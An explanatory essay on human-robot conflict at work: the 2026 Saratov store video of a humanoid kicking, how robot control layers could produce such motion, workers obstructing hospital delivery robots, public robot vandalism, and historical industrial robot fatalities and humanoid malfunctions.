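# Human-robot conflict at work: provocation, force and de-escalation

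## What happens when someone provokes a robot?

Human-robot conflict includes people shoving, blocking, insulting and sometimes wrecking robots. It also includes robots injuring people, mostly because something malfunctions or someone makes a mistake. Both matter more as robots move from fenced factory cells into warehouses, hospitals and shops, where employees and customers stand within reach of them. Some of these machines are embodied AI, AI systems that sense and act through a physical body such as an arm, a wheeled base or a humanoid frame. Their makers and the employers who use them must decide how these machines should respond to hostility and whether they may ever use force.

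In early September 2026, a video from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, spread around the world because it seemed to show a robot responding to a push with kicks.

### The Saratov video

The shop, Volga Store, uses a small humanoid named Syoma as a "technical consultant" and an attraction. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* describes a customer shaking hands with an employee and then holding out a hand to the robot, which does not move. The customer pushes it lightly. The robot then advances, swinging its arms and kicking, while the customer backs away. One employee tries to stop it, a second runs in from the back of the shop, and one of them finally grabs it from behind.

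Reports broadly agree on that much, and none mentions a serious injury. However, one kick seems to hit an employee in the groin, according to Nova's *Хуманоиден робот нападна клиент на магазин, след като го бутна* (2026), a Bulgarian report. If so, the staff who took hold of the robot were at greater risk than the man who pushed it.

Accounts conflict on how the incident ended. In Charter 97's *В России робот вступил в драку с покупателем магазина* (2026), an employee presses the power button on the robot's back. In Soha's *Robot Nga gây chấn động khi đòi "tương tác" ngược*, staff throw the robot to the floor. Nova reports that after about 20 seconds the robot abruptly stopped moving and raised its arms into a T.

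Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* quotes the shop's Instagram post, which says that Syoma got out of control and tried to attack a customer for unknown reasons. The post adds that Syoma is undergoing a "restart of emotions" and that the customer got away with a slight fright and perhaps a new iPhone. It reads like advertising copy and doesn't explain what caused the incident. ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* notes that no technical explanation is public. Many viewers took the robot for a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, but ENTER.CO adds that nobody has confirmed the model, so it is unclear which manufacturer should explain the incident.

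The shop may well have staged the scene. It regularly publishes comic videos with the robot, including a series about Syoma going on a date. Tom's Guide's *Humanoid robot fights back after man pushes it in store* traces the clip to the shop's account and doubts that AI generated it, but still considers it likely that the shop faked the incident. The main evidence is that a woman behind the counter ignores the fight, which the article admits is weak. The clip's resemblance to security footage is weak evidence either way, because such footage can be faked. WHYY's *Philly pranksters admit hitchBOT video was hoax* reports that two video bloggers fabricated surveillance footage after the hitchhiking robot hitchBOT was destroyed in Philadelphia, and that news outlets used it to keep the story going.

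It is still unknown whether someone staged the Saratov scene, whether a person was operating the robot, and whether it moved on its own. Understanding what each possibility would involve requires knowing what makes a humanoid move.

### The layers that produce a robot's behaviour

A humanoid robot runs several layered control systems at once, and "the robot kicked" can describe the output of any of them.

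The lowest level of control is balance. Inertial sensors measure how the body tilts and accelerates, other sensors measure the joint angles, and software computes many times a second how to bring the centre of mass back over the feet. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* explains, in discussing the video, that a robot may respond to a push by shifting its trunk, swinging its arms or taking a step. If the robot is modelled as an inverted pendulum whose mass stays at height *h*, and a push leaves that mass moving at speed *v*, a foot has to land roughly *v* × √(*h*/*g*) away in the direction of the push, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. For a mass 0.7 metres up moving at half a metre per second, the distance is about 13 centimetres. The calculation doesn't require a camera or any information about who pushed the robot.

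Stored motion routines run on top of balance control. They are sequences of joint movements that someone has recorded or trained in advance, such as a wave, a dance or a boxing combination. A button, an app, a spoken command or a touch sensor can start one. A simple routine then runs to its end no matter who is standing in front of the robot. Fighting routines are common in the industry. Unitree offers combat routines for the G1, according to ENTER.CO, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Here Comes World's First Unitree Store* (2026) invites shoppers to watch humanoids box.

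Teleoperation is control of a robot by a person at a distance. The operator may steer each limb or just press a button that starts a routine, and bystanders may not know there is an operator. Annie Lab's *VR-controlled restocking robot video was shot in Japan* (2024) describes a robot that filled shelves in a Tokyo convenience store while its operator sat in an office more than 7 kilometres away. The operator's commands usually work together with the robot's automatic balance control. Ngo's *China's humanoid robot withstands martial arts kicks in viral 'violence test' video* (2025) reports a laboratory test in Shenzhen in which a G1 threw kicks under remote control, slipped on a carpet and got up. Its own controller then kept it standing through about nine hard kicks from a demonstrator.

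Some robots also have a high-level AI planner, typically a model that takes in camera images and speech and picks the next action, such as greeting a visitor or walking to a shelf. The lower layers then carry out that action. A planner could represent a push as something a particular person did and select a response for that reason, but nobody has shown that Syoma has a planner.

A safety-rated stop is one that engineers designed and tested to work even when other parts of the system fail. It can be a protective stop, which a safety function triggers automatically, for example when a sensor detects a person too close, or an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button. When the power is off, brakes can hold the joints of an arm bolted to the floor, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto somebody. Infobae gives the weight of a G1 as 35 kilograms. If the motors stay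 on, however, a faulty controller can keep swinging the limbs. Kiến Thức and Soha both raise this dilemma, which is the main reason stop rules written for industrial arms fit humanoids badly.

### Where the kicks could have come from

Balance control explains the first moment of the Saratov video well but the rest badly. Nova reports that the robot first steps back a little, as the pendulum model predicts. It then kicks towards the customer, against the direction of the push. Mint suggests that the kicks could also have been an attempt to regain balance, and Soha argues that a controller with disturbed sensors can misjudge which way to step. Recovery movements can be violent. According to a man cited by Futurism who claims to work for a rival firm, a fallen G1 kicked someone in the nose because it had been trained to do whatever it takes to stand up. But Syoma had not fallen, and Nova reports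 that it began playing music like the soundtrack of a fight scene and took up a wide stance before it kicked, which no balance controller does.

The music (unless someone added it afterwards), the stance, the abrupt end and the T-pose all fit a stored fight routine. A robot can hold its arms out only while its motors have power, so the T-pose suggests that the sequence ended by itself or on a command, and that nobody had yet cut the power.

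The kicks therefore most likely came from a routine, but it is unclear what started it. Tom's Guide noticed that the employee in the black shirt seems to touch the robot's back just before it takes a fighting stance. The employee may have pressed a button. Someone off camera may instead have used a remote control, or the shop may have set up the robot to start the routine when pushed. Alternatively, the robot could have been copying an operator's movements, as a G1 was when it kicked an engineer in the test covered by OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025).

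These possibilities can look the same on video, but they would look different in the robot's records, provided it keeps such records and their clocks are synchronized.

| Origin of the kick | What would have happened | What the logs would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Balance control | The controller misjudged the tilt after the push and threw out a leg | A jolt in the inertial data, then leg commands from the balance controller, with no routine running |
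| Stored routine | A button, app or touch sensor started a fight sequence | A start command with the routine's name, the time and the triggering device; joint angles that match the stored file |
| Teleoperation | A person steered the limbs | Incoming control signals just before each movement, with the identity of the paired device |
| AI planner | A model processed the push and selected a movement | The model's input and output, followed by its call to a lower layer |

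An investigator would find which layer commanded the leg, then what activated that layer, and keep tracing back to a person's input, a sensor threshold or a planner's output. The stop records should settle the dispute about how the incident ended by showing whether a protective stop fired, someone pressed the emergency stop, or the routine finished. Even without logs, anyone who identified the robot's model could run its fight routines in an empty room and compare them with the footage.

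Logs would not show whether the incident was staged, because pressing a button by accident and pressing it for the camera would leave the same entry. Finding out would require the shop's messages, the unedited recording or a candid account from an employee.

### Why "attack" is a finding and not a description

Headlines in several languages said that the robot attacked a customer. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes the same claim in its AI incident monitor, which has AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) says the robot "unexpectedly" attacked after the push. The entry describes the robot's autonomy as uncertain but infers some autonomy partly from its humanoid form, which doesn't show whether a robot is autonomous. It also lists the case under physical injury, although the shop reported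 that everyone was fine.

An attack is an attempt to hurt someone, so a person who stumbles and knocks a colleague down has not attacked anybody. We can apply the same test to a machine without deciding whether machines have minds. A robot's kick is an attack if the system registered the push as a person's act, selected the kick because of that, and aimed it at the person. The Romanian article *Un robot umanoid era să ia la bătaie clienții unui magazin* observes that the footage does not establish whether the robot registered the push as a person's act. It is also doubtful that the robot aimed the kick. It moved towards the customer and later seemed to turn on the employees, but a fixed routine facing the customer would begin the same way, and two people wrestling with a robot will turn it.

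If an operator or a prankster set off the kicks, that person may have intended them. The wording used to describe the incident also affects what an employer does next. The obvious response to an "attack" is to get rid of the robot or scold the customer, but if "an employee's touch started a fight routine", the obvious response is to delete fight routines from any machine that works among people.

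### Terms for provocation and force

Several of the terms that follow depend on the reason for an act, so the same caution applies to them.

*Provocation* is human conduct towards a robot that would be hostile towards a person, such as shoving, blocking, taunting or insulting. A warehouse picker who blocks a delivery robot for fun provokes it, whether or not he means harm or the robot feels hurt. *Robot abuse* is persistent verbal or physical provocation, including damage, such as when a night worker kicks the same cleaning robot every shift until its bumper cracks. The push in Saratov was a mild provocation, and nothing suggests abuse.

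*Retaliation* is force or hostility directed at a person because of something they did earlier, rather than to stop a present danger. For example, if a hospital porter slaps a robot's screen and walks off, and the robot then rams the porter's trolley because of the slap, the robot is retaliating. *Self-protection* is a robot's use of force to prevent damage to itself, as when a robot arm shoves back a worker who is trying to snap off its gripper. Moving away does not count because it involves no force. *Defence of others* is a robot's use of force to protect a person from an attacker, as when a security robot pushes an intruder off a receptionist. Some researchers call this "robot self-defense", which blurs the difference between protecting a person and protecting equipment.

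When the robot in the Saratov clip kicked, the push was over and the customer was backing away. Even if the robot chose its kicks in response to him, they would have been retaliation, so Tom's Guide was wrong to call the clip probably the first sight of a robot trying to defend itself.

Two conditions recur in arguments about when force is permissible. *Necessity* requires that nothing less harmful, including retreat, would stop the threat. A mobile robot fails this condition if it pushes over a man swinging a pallet hook when it could have rolled out of his reach. *Proportionality* requires that the force does not cause excessive harm compared with the harm it prevents. A robot that breaks a worker's wrist to save its camera fails this condition, even if it could not have saved the camera any other way.

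*De-escalation* is behaviour meant to lower the risk of violence without using force, such as giving space, speaking calmly or calling a person to help. If a visitor starts shouting at a reception robot, the robot can back away a metre, lower its volume and page the shift manager.

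## Why do people attack or obstruct robots?

Some of the best evidence on hostility to robots at work comes from hospitals that use robots to move supplies. Many of these robots are automated guided vehicles (AGVs), which take carts of food, linen, waste or medical supplies between departments along set routes. Porters used to push those carts, so the robots affect their jobs directly. Nurses, cleaners and visitors often have to share corridors with the robots.

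### Sabotage in an English hospital

*Robots, AI and work* (Lloyd and Payne, 2019) describes how two hospitals introduced automated guided vehicles (AGVs). In an English hospital, managers didn't guarantee porters other jobs, left the unions out and spent little time talking to staff. The unions opposed the robots, and the researchers heard reports of workers deliberately blocking the robots' paths and covering their sensors. Three years later, this hospital still used its AGVs far less than the others in the study. A Scottish hospital consulted the unions from the start. Workers there also feared for their jobs at first, but the unions' involvement eased those fears and the introduction went more smoothly.

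Both kinds of sabotage exploit a safety feature. An AGV can carry up to 500 kilograms, so it stops automatically when something comes close to its path. A porter can disable one for an hour without breaking anything by leaving a cart in front of it, then say he forgot to move the cart.

The sabotage is known only from reports, and nobody counted the incidents. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, such as their layout. Only seven hospitals in Norway and the UK had AGVs at the time, too few for a statistical comparison.

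For a second study, *Fewer jobs, better jobs* (2021), Lloyd and Payne visited three hospitals in Norway and two in Scotland and interviewed 34 people, including managers, technicians, porters and union representatives. The robots replaced labour. Interviewees at three of the hospitals estimated they would have needed between 15 and 30 more workers without the robots. But agreements in both countries guaranteed continued employment, and no porter was made redundant. The study mentions early anxiety but no sabotage. Porters were glad to stop pushing heavy carts, and managers at one Norwegian hospital said absence among logistics porters had fallen from 19% to 8%.

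Workers seem to care more about keeping their jobs than about whether a robot replaces labour. It is less clear how much consultation adds to a job guarantee. A union leader at one Norwegian hospital said the director had already decided to buy the robots, and a Scottish union officer said management tended to do what it wanted anyway. If the unions had that little influence, the guarantee may have mattered more than the consultation. But the hospitals offered both, so the study can't separate their effects.

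Staff in the Norwegian hospitals that Lloyd and Payne studied had secure jobs, but they still obstructed the robots by leaving boxes in corridors and putting carts in the wrong place. One manager of the automated guided vehicles thought that people caused about 85% of the problems, mostly staff rather than visitors. Another described a robot stuck behind a single box while the delay spread through the whole system. Lloyd and Payne treat this as a problem of shared space, and the interviews contain no sign of malice.

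This makes sabotage hard to identify. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) argues that physical attacks on robots are easy to detect because the robot can't continue its task. The stoppage is easy to detect, but the motive isn't, because a box left by a hurried nurse stops an AGV just as one left by an angry porter does. A covered sensor is better evidence of intent, although sensors also get dirty on their own.

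### Why one ward resented a robot that another liked

Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied one hospital where some units resisted an autonomous delivery robot and others made it part of their routine. They used ethnographic data, which are detailed records of people's everyday work. Staff in the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and felt that the robot brought them more trouble than benefit. Their corridors were also busy and cluttered, so the robot often broke down there. In the post-partum units, which care for mothers and newborns, staff fitted the robot into their work and social life.

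Much of the difference between how staff on the post-natal and cancer wards reacted to the robot came from their patients. According to a summary of the study, Boinot's *A robot as a co-worker*, the post-natal ward had fewer emergencies, its staff did less multitasking, and a maintenance worker was always there to load linen onto the robot. *How do people react to a robot colleague* identifies the robot as Aethon's TUG and quotes a worker on the post-natal ward who called it "my buddy". Staff on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying, partly because it couldn't tell whether it had arrived at a good time.

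This is the clearest evidence that a robot can provoke hostility just by getting in the way. The wards had the same employer and the same kind of robot, so neither the robot's appearance nor a general dislike of automation can explain why they reacted differently. Personality is also an unlikely explanation, unless hostile people are more likely to work on cancer wards. Fear of losing work could still have played a part if the robot took over more tasks on some wards than on others. The evidence also comes from only one hospital, and resisting a robot is very different from kicking it. *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality* (Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela, 2018) mentions medical staff who locked a delivery robot away whenever they could, while others used it to make their day more efficient.

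Robots at work can also be popular. Lee, Kiesler and colleagues (2012), in *Ripple Effects of an Embedded Social Agent*, ran a snack-delivery robot in a workplace for four months and found that employees were polite to it, protected it and sometimes became jealous over it. It probably helped that the robot brought them food and replaced nobody they knew. Stanford Magazine's *Will They Eat Our Lunch* describes two robots, Dazzle and Frost, that were popular with staff, and the director of housekeeping pointed out that they didn't take jobs. The article also cites the researcher Pamela Hinds, who says delivery robots annoy co-workers when they get stuck or block the way. These accounts fit the hospital evidence, although staff who dislike a robot may not tell their manager first.

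### Attacks on robots in public

Better-known attacks happened on streets, where the attackers had no employer to complain to. The hitchhiking robot hitchBOT was a social experiment by the researchers David Smith and Frauke Zeller. It crossed Canada and travelled around Germany without serious trouble. In 2015, someone in Philadelphia tore off its head and arms two weeks into its trip through the United States.

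In 2017 an animal charity in San Francisco used a K5, a wheeled security robot made by Knightscope, for surveillance outside its premises. Homeless people nearby accused the robot of harassing them. People threw a tarpaulin over it, knocked it down and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors, and the charity then withdrew it. In 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people set fire to several Waymo driverless taxis.

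*Robot Vandalism* (2026) uses these three cases to argue that some such damage is ideological or political, meaning that people destroy a robot to express or achieve something in a wider struggle over public space and power. Most research on human-robot interaction instead treats the damage as senseless or immoral, and therefore tries to prevent it by improving the robot or educating the public. On the paper's view, giving the K5 a friendlier face would not have protected it.

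Older theories of vandalism suggest why people might attack robots. *Defacing the map* (2014) explains that in 1973 the criminologist Stanley Cohen classified vandalism by purpose: to steal, draw attention to a cause, take revenge, play, or vent rage. A later researcher added winning status among friends. These motives can overlap, so a teenager who tips over a delivery robot may want the pizza inside, his friends' approval, or both.

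The K5 is the most convincing of the three cases. Its attackers had a specific complaint, that the robot was harassing them, and they responded by blinding it and knocking it down. Workers in the English hospital reportedly blinded the AGVs too, by covering their sensors. Someone who just wanted to smash a machine would have little reason to block its cameras.

The motive for the Waymo fires is less clear. The cars carry cameras and belong to a large technology company, so a protester might see them as part of what the protest opposes. But a driverless car is also easy to burn because nobody is inside to object. The political explanation would be much stronger if people mostly spared ordinary cars parked on the same streets.

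hitchBOT is the weakest case. The robot did no one's job and patrolled no one's street, and without an explanation from whoever destroyed it, a political motive is guesswork.

Three famous attacks can show that political motives exist, but not how common they are. Such motives may still help explain attacks on robots at work. *Defacing the map* describes Fisher and Baron's 1982 theory that people vandalise property to even out what they see as unfair treatment. Critics have objected that theories of this kind don't explain the social conditions that cause crime. Still, porters who heard nothing about their future until the robots arrived had an obvious reason to feel unfairly treated, and the robots were easier to reach than the managers who bought them.

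### How children escalate

Some people attack robots without any apparent grievance. Three boys, for example, beat up a humanoid robot in a shopping mall in Osaka. *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children* (Yamada, Kanda and Tomita, 2023) gives the most detailed account of this kind of behaviour. It covers nine children who had seriously abused a robot, by kicking or punching it, and traces what each one did from first seeing the robot to walking away. It uses the Trajectory Equifinality Model, which charts the different paths by which people arrive at the same outcome.

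In a four-stage model based on these nine cases, a child approaches the robot, abuses it mildly, then physically, and finally severely. At each stage, other people's actions seem to push the child further. Children approach when other children are already there, start mild abuse when another child is doing it, and become physical when another child does. The step to severe abuse is associated with another child joining in or other people encouraging it.

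The nine children can't show how often any of this happens, because the researchers chose them for having reached the last stage. The model therefore leaves out children who stopped earlier. A follow-up study addressed part of this problem. The researchers coded 12 hours of data on 522 children who visited the area and checked whether the social influences at the first three stages correlated with the predicted behaviour. For the last stage, they used 40 hours of data that included 363 children who physically abused the robot. All five influences correlated with the children's behaviour.

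Correlation alone doesn't rule out other explanations. Friends tend to be alike, so two boys may both kick a robot because they both like kicking things, not because one copied the other. Researchers could test for copying by having an attendant step in at random moments, then checking whether the children who arrive next still escalate. If copying causes the escalation, interrupting the first offender should protect the robot for a while afterwards.

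The model is a good account of group play and perhaps also of curiosity, since children may begin by testing what the robot will do. It is less clear how much of it applies to adults at work, and nobody has tested whether they go through the same stages. Supervisors usually know who their employees are, and employees usually want to keep their jobs, which should deter most of them. But they meet the same robot every shift. If one member of a night crew finds that stepping in front of a cleaning robot makes it stop, the others may start doing it too, and the game could go on for months, whereas a child's visit lasts minutes.

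### Mindless robots and hostile people

People might also mistreat robots because they believe robots have no mind that could be hurt. Keijsers and Bartneck tested this in *Mindless Robots get Bullied* (2018) by measuring how much participants verbally abused a virtual robot. Participants who attributed less mind to the robot responded more aggressively.

The rest of the results fit the theory less well. Among people, feeling powerful makes it easier to see others as less than human, so the researchers primed some participants to feel powerful. The priming did not make them attribute less mind to the robot, and they abused the less humanlike robot significantly less than unprimed participants did. Human likeness alone didn't predict aggression either. The main link is also a correlation, and someone who has just insulted a robot has a motive to decide that it has no mind. In at least one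 later experiment, people who explicitly said a robot had a mind were no less likely to mistreat it.

Online comments raise a further problem for this explanation. Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues (2018), in *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities*, analysed YouTube comments on three very humanlike robots built to look like women. They classed sexualising, racist or abusive comments as dehumanising. These made up 42% of comments on Bina48, which looks like a Black woman, 36% on Yangyang, which looks Asian, and 18% on Nadine, which looks White. The figures for videos of three matched human celebrities were between 11% and 17%. With only one robot and one video per group, something else about Bina48 or its video could have caused the difference. But people who use racial and sexual insults against a robot seem to be insulting the kind of person it resembles,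 rather than treating it like a vending machine. They may do so more freely because nobody can be hurt.

Looking human may also help a robot. *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) found that people who saw a robot being abused were more protective of it if it was in the uncanny valley, meaning it looked almost but not quite human. This finding is about onlookers, though, and does little to explain why people attack robots.

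People who attack robots may be hostile in general. In their Twitter study, Strait and colleagues picked 20 users who had abused Bina48 or another robot, Sophia, and 20 who had written to the same robots without abuse, then read 50 other tweets from each user. On average, 15% of these tweets were abusive among users who had abused a robot, compared with 3% among the others.

That is a large difference, but the tweets came from around the time of the message to the robot, so the abusive users may have been hostile by character or just in a bad mood that week. The abusive group also varied widely, and some of its members were probably quite civil to people. Insulting a robot on Twitter also carries little risk, while a warehouse worker who shoves one does it in front of colleagues and possibly a camera. That worker may be a different sort of person from someone who insults Sophia online.

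Hostile personality seems a weak general explanation for why people attack or obstruct robots at work. It may explain an individual employee who abuses both the robot and other people, but it doesn't easily explain why whole wards in the same hospital reacted differently, or why reports of sabotage came from the hospital that offered no job guarantee.

### How common is abuse?

Strait and colleagues report rates of robot abuse ranging from 8% for explicit physical abuse to just under 50% for verbal aggression. They add that most people neither abuse robots nor approve of others doing so. The range is wide mainly because the underlying studies measured different things.

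| Estimate | What it measures | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Explicit physical abuse | Children meeting a social robot |
| About 10% to over 40% | Share of comments that are abusive | Conversations with, and comments about, artificial agents |
| Over 38% | Share of students who were abusive | A virtual teaching assistant in supervised classrooms |
| Just under 50% | Verbal aggression | Probably online comments |

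The share of comments that are abusive can differ greatly from the share of people who write abuse. If one user writes twenty insults and twenty other users write one polite remark each, half of the comments are abusive but only about 5% of the people are. The figure also depends on what counts as abuse. Strait and her colleagues include sexual and racist remarks, and in the Twitter study calling a robot stupid was enough to count. Insulting a robot is also easier than kicking one, especially anonymously. The robot's design can affect the figure too. According to Strait and colleagues, more than 40% of the comments on female-looking androids in an earlier sample were abusive.

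Even figures for physical abuse depend on the place and the method. In the data Yamada and colleagues used for their last stage, 363 children physically abused the robot in 40 hours, about nine an hour. Their other recordings show about 44 child visitors an hour. If the area was equally busy in both, roughly one child in five physically abused the robot, well above 8%. The comparison is rough, since the researchers may have chosen the 40 hours of data because they contained abuse.

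None of these figures comes from a workplace, so an employer shouldn't use them to predict what staff will do. Incidents per hour of robot operation would be a better measure, with blocked routes, covered sensors and blows recorded separately.

### What each explanation means for an employer

An employer who finds a robot blocked or damaged should first look for a pattern. If the robot stops at the same corner on every shift, the route is probably bad. If it stops all over the building but only on Thursday nights, a group may be blocking it for fun. Sensors covered in several departments soon after a rumour about redundancies suggest a grievance. It also helps to ask staff directly, especially if they can answer anonymously through a union representative.

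When a robot gets in the way, managers should change its work rather than try to change the workers' attitudes. It can avoid the ward during the busiest hour, wait somewhere other than the main corridor, or deliver only when somebody is free to unload it. Separate routes work better but cost more. The Scottish hospitals built tunnels and lifts for their AGVs, while the technical head of one Norwegian hospital thought that separate space would have doubled or tripled the price. Managers should also check who benefits. If a robot saves the stores department time by making work for nurses, the nurses have good reason to resent it.

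If staff fear for their jobs, employers should guarantee redeployment, preferably before ordering the robots. They should also start consulting staff then, while staff can still influence the plans. One Scottish union official joined managers on a trip to see the automated guided vehicles in a Norwegian hospital, and the visit helped overcome early scepticism. If the employer plans to cut jobs, consultation can't remove the grievance, and managers should expect some resistance whatever the robot looks like.

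If workers object to surveillance, their employer should explain what the robot's cameras record, who can see the footage, how long it is kept, and whether managers can use it to discipline staff. The robots in the hospital studies carried supplies and did not police staff, so those studies can't show how workers react to a robot that polices them. The K5 case suggests that people under surveillance may target the sensors directly. An employer whose robots patrol a pavement or car park should also talk to the people who use that space, because they have no union meeting where they can complain.

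Group play is easiest to stop early. If the escalation model holds for adults, a supervisor should step in when someone starts taunting the robot, before others join in. Moving the robot away from its audience may also help. This matters most in shops and lobbies, where children and bored customers gather around a robot.

The evidence that people attack robots because they see them as mindless is too mixed to justify spending much on giving robots faces, names or personalities. An employee who is abusive towards everybody is a problem for management, and colleagues need protection more than the robot does. Strait and colleagues suggest that robots could predict aggression by keeping a model of each person they meet. At work, the robot would then be keeping records of employees' tempers. This might identify a few bullies, but it would also give other employees a good reason to obstruct the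 robot, for example by covering its cameras.

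## How do robots come to injure workers?

Robots in the United States have mostly killed people who were repairing, cleaning or unjamming them. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, counted 41 deaths, at least 24 of them during maintenance. In 34 cases the robot was stationary, often an arm that repeats a programmed movement. These machines look very different from a humanoid in a shop, but newer robots hurt people in some of the same ways.

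### Robots that start during maintenance

Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, died on 4 July 1981 while checking a faulty robot. Opening the safety barrier around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada jumped over the barrier and then apparently started the robot by accident. It pinned him against a neighbouring machine. His colleagues couldn't stop the robot because they didn't know how it worked. The plant later removed it and put man-high fences around the two that remained.

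The barrier's switch detected only when someone opened the barrier, so it did not protect anyone who climbed over. The standard precaution is lockout, in which the worker cuts the power, padlocks the power switch and keeps the key until the job is over. This prevents anyone, including the worker, from restarting the machine by mistake.

Lockout fails if people misjudge which machines are live. In 2021, an engineer at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, began working on three robots without realising that only two were off. The third kept moving, pinned him against a surface and pushed its claws into his back and arm. A colleague pressed an emergency stop, and the engineer got free and fell down a scrap-metal chute. Ivanova (2023), in *A Tesla factory robot reportedly attacked a worker and left them bleeding*, takes this account from the news site The Information, which relied on two unnamed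 witnesses. Tesla also reported to the county that a robot had given a worker a cut or open wound, so the injury is well supported, but the more graphic details depend on the witnesses. Some later articles date the injury to 2023, when The Information published the story. Nothing in the account suggests an attack, despite the headline. Trying to start all three robots before going near them would probably have exposed the mistake.

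Mobile robots can injure workers when they restart by themselves. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes a death in 2015 at a water bottling company in Washington State that used driverless forklifts. When a forklift's sensors detected an obstruction, it stopped and sounded an alarm. Once the obstruction was gone, it drove on by itself unless someone had put it into emergency stop. A dock coordinator heard the alarm and probably bent or knelt under the raised forks, where the sensors couldn't detect him, to pull off a piece of plastic. With the plastic gone, the forklift resumed work and its forks came down on him.

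This design makes the sabotage reported in the English hospital more dangerous than it looks. If a delivery robot restarts by itself and has a blind spot, a porter who blocks it with a cart endangers whoever moves the cart. No injury like this is on record, but a robot that people often block should wait for someone to press a button before it moves again.

### People in the path of a programmed motion

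A conventional robot arm moves through a list of joint positions on a fixed schedule. If a person's body blocks the arm, a simple controller raises the motor torque to correct the delay, so the arm pushes harder.

A robotic arm used to retrieve parts killed Robert Williams at a Ford casting plant in Michigan in January 1979. He died more than two years before Urada, who is often described in print as the first person killed by a robot. According to Layne, the arm kept working after it struck Williams, and nobody found him for half an hour.

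In 1984, another Michigan worker entered the cell of an automated die-casting system without shutting off the power. Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019) reports that the robot pinned him between its rear end and a safety pole. The back of a turning arm swings the opposite way from the gripper, so someone who watches only the gripper can miss it. The pole left him no room to move away.

People also step into a robot's path because a robot waiting for its next cycle looks the same as one that is off. In 2001 a worker put his head under a robot at an injection moulding machine, and the machine cycled and crushed his head against the frame. (Claims Journal reports that he was inspecting the machine's contents, while Layne, apparently describing the same death, says he was looking for tools.) In another of Layne's cases, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, which set a robotic platform moving.

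### Operators' mistakes

Some injuries happen when a robot responds correctly to its controls but the operator is standing in the wrong place. Schoonover and colleagues describe two such injuries in Washington State, both involving demolition robots, remote-controlled machines used for jobs such as breaking up concrete.

One operator, wearing the controller on his waist, had just repositioned the machine and wanted to move its power cable, but he hadn't put the machine into emergency stop. The controller bumped against the machine, which moved and crushed him against a wall. The other operator stood in the narrow space between the machine and the side of an excavation. When he tried to press the breaker harder into the concrete, he lifted one of the machine's outriggers (stabilizing legs) off the ground. The machine shifted forward and the outrigger came down on his foot, breaking bones and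 damaging nerves.

Both men worked right beside the machine, although a remote control should keep people away from it. The state's investigators advise operators to stay outside a marked-off risk zone and to use the emergency stop before entering it, even to move a cable.

An engineer made a similar mistake in 2025 during a motion test of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Lam (2025) explains in *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* that the engineer wore a motion-capture suit and the robot copied his movements. He threw a martial arts kick while he and the robot were facing the same way, and the robot's copy of the kick hit him in the groin. This is one of the few clear cases of a humanoid hurting someone at work.

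### Humanoids that thrash when they hang

Engineers often hang a humanoid from a frame during tests so that it can't fall over, but hanging it can disrupt the software that keeps it upright.

A standing robot corrects a tilt by pushing against the floor. In a simple controller, the correcting torque is *kθ* + *dω*, where *θ* is the tilt, *ω* is how fast the tilt is changing, and *k* and *d* are constants that the engineers choose. On the floor, the push reduces the tilt and the torque fades. When the robot hangs from a strap, its feet have nothing to push against and the strap may hold its body at an angle, so the controller keeps applying torque and the legs swing freely. This jerks the body, which causes a new tilt and another correction. Many humanoids instead use a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands. If engineers trained the policy only on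 the ground, nobody can be sure what it will do in the air.

This is the usual explanation for a video that spread in May 2025, showing what appears to be an H1, a 1.8-metre Unitree humanoid, flailing on its tether close to two people. heise online's *Malfunction* places the scene in an unidentified Chinese factory and reports that the engineers switched the robot off before it could injure anyone. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* traces it to a YouTube channel, which thought the robot was at a public event, and notes that Unitree had not confirmed it. The article also suggests that the handlers may have run a program that didn't execute as expected.

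Better evidence comes from a second H1, owned by the robot combat company REK. In July 2025 it thrashed on a crane and brought the whole apparatus down near several technicians. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, quotes REK's Cix Liv, who blamed human error and said the team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Liv also asked people to make the clip go viral to pay for repairs, and some viewers suspected a stunt. But his explanation makes his own team look careless, which is a reason to believe it.

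Nobody was hurt either time, but the H1 is strong enough to injure someone. New Atlas gives its joint torque as 360 newton-metres. At the end of a leg 0.8 metres long, that is a force of 450 newtons, about the robot's own weight, and a fast swing can hit harder. Restraining a humanoid by hand, as the shop staff did in Saratov, is also risky, because grabbing it from behind or lifting it can upset its balance control in the same way as a strap. People should first cut the power or stop the motion if they can do so from outside its reach.

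As with Saratov, the OECD's incident monitor treats the May video as an attack that caused physical injury, although the malfunction injured nobody. OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* is one entry for the video. OECD's *Violent AI Robot Incident in a Chinese Factory*, which apparently covers the same video, describes a "rogue" robot trying to free itself. A count of entries would therefore include one malfunction as two attacks.

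### The humanoid videos of 2026

On 7 September 2026, a camera in Shaoxing, in eastern China, filmed a humanoid robot kicking towards an engineer during a test. In adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), the engineer starts the robot's program, and seconds later it kicks the remote control out of his hand. He dodges another movement, picks up the remote and moves away. The robot then bends forward in what looks like a martial arts bow. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the engineer was unhurt.

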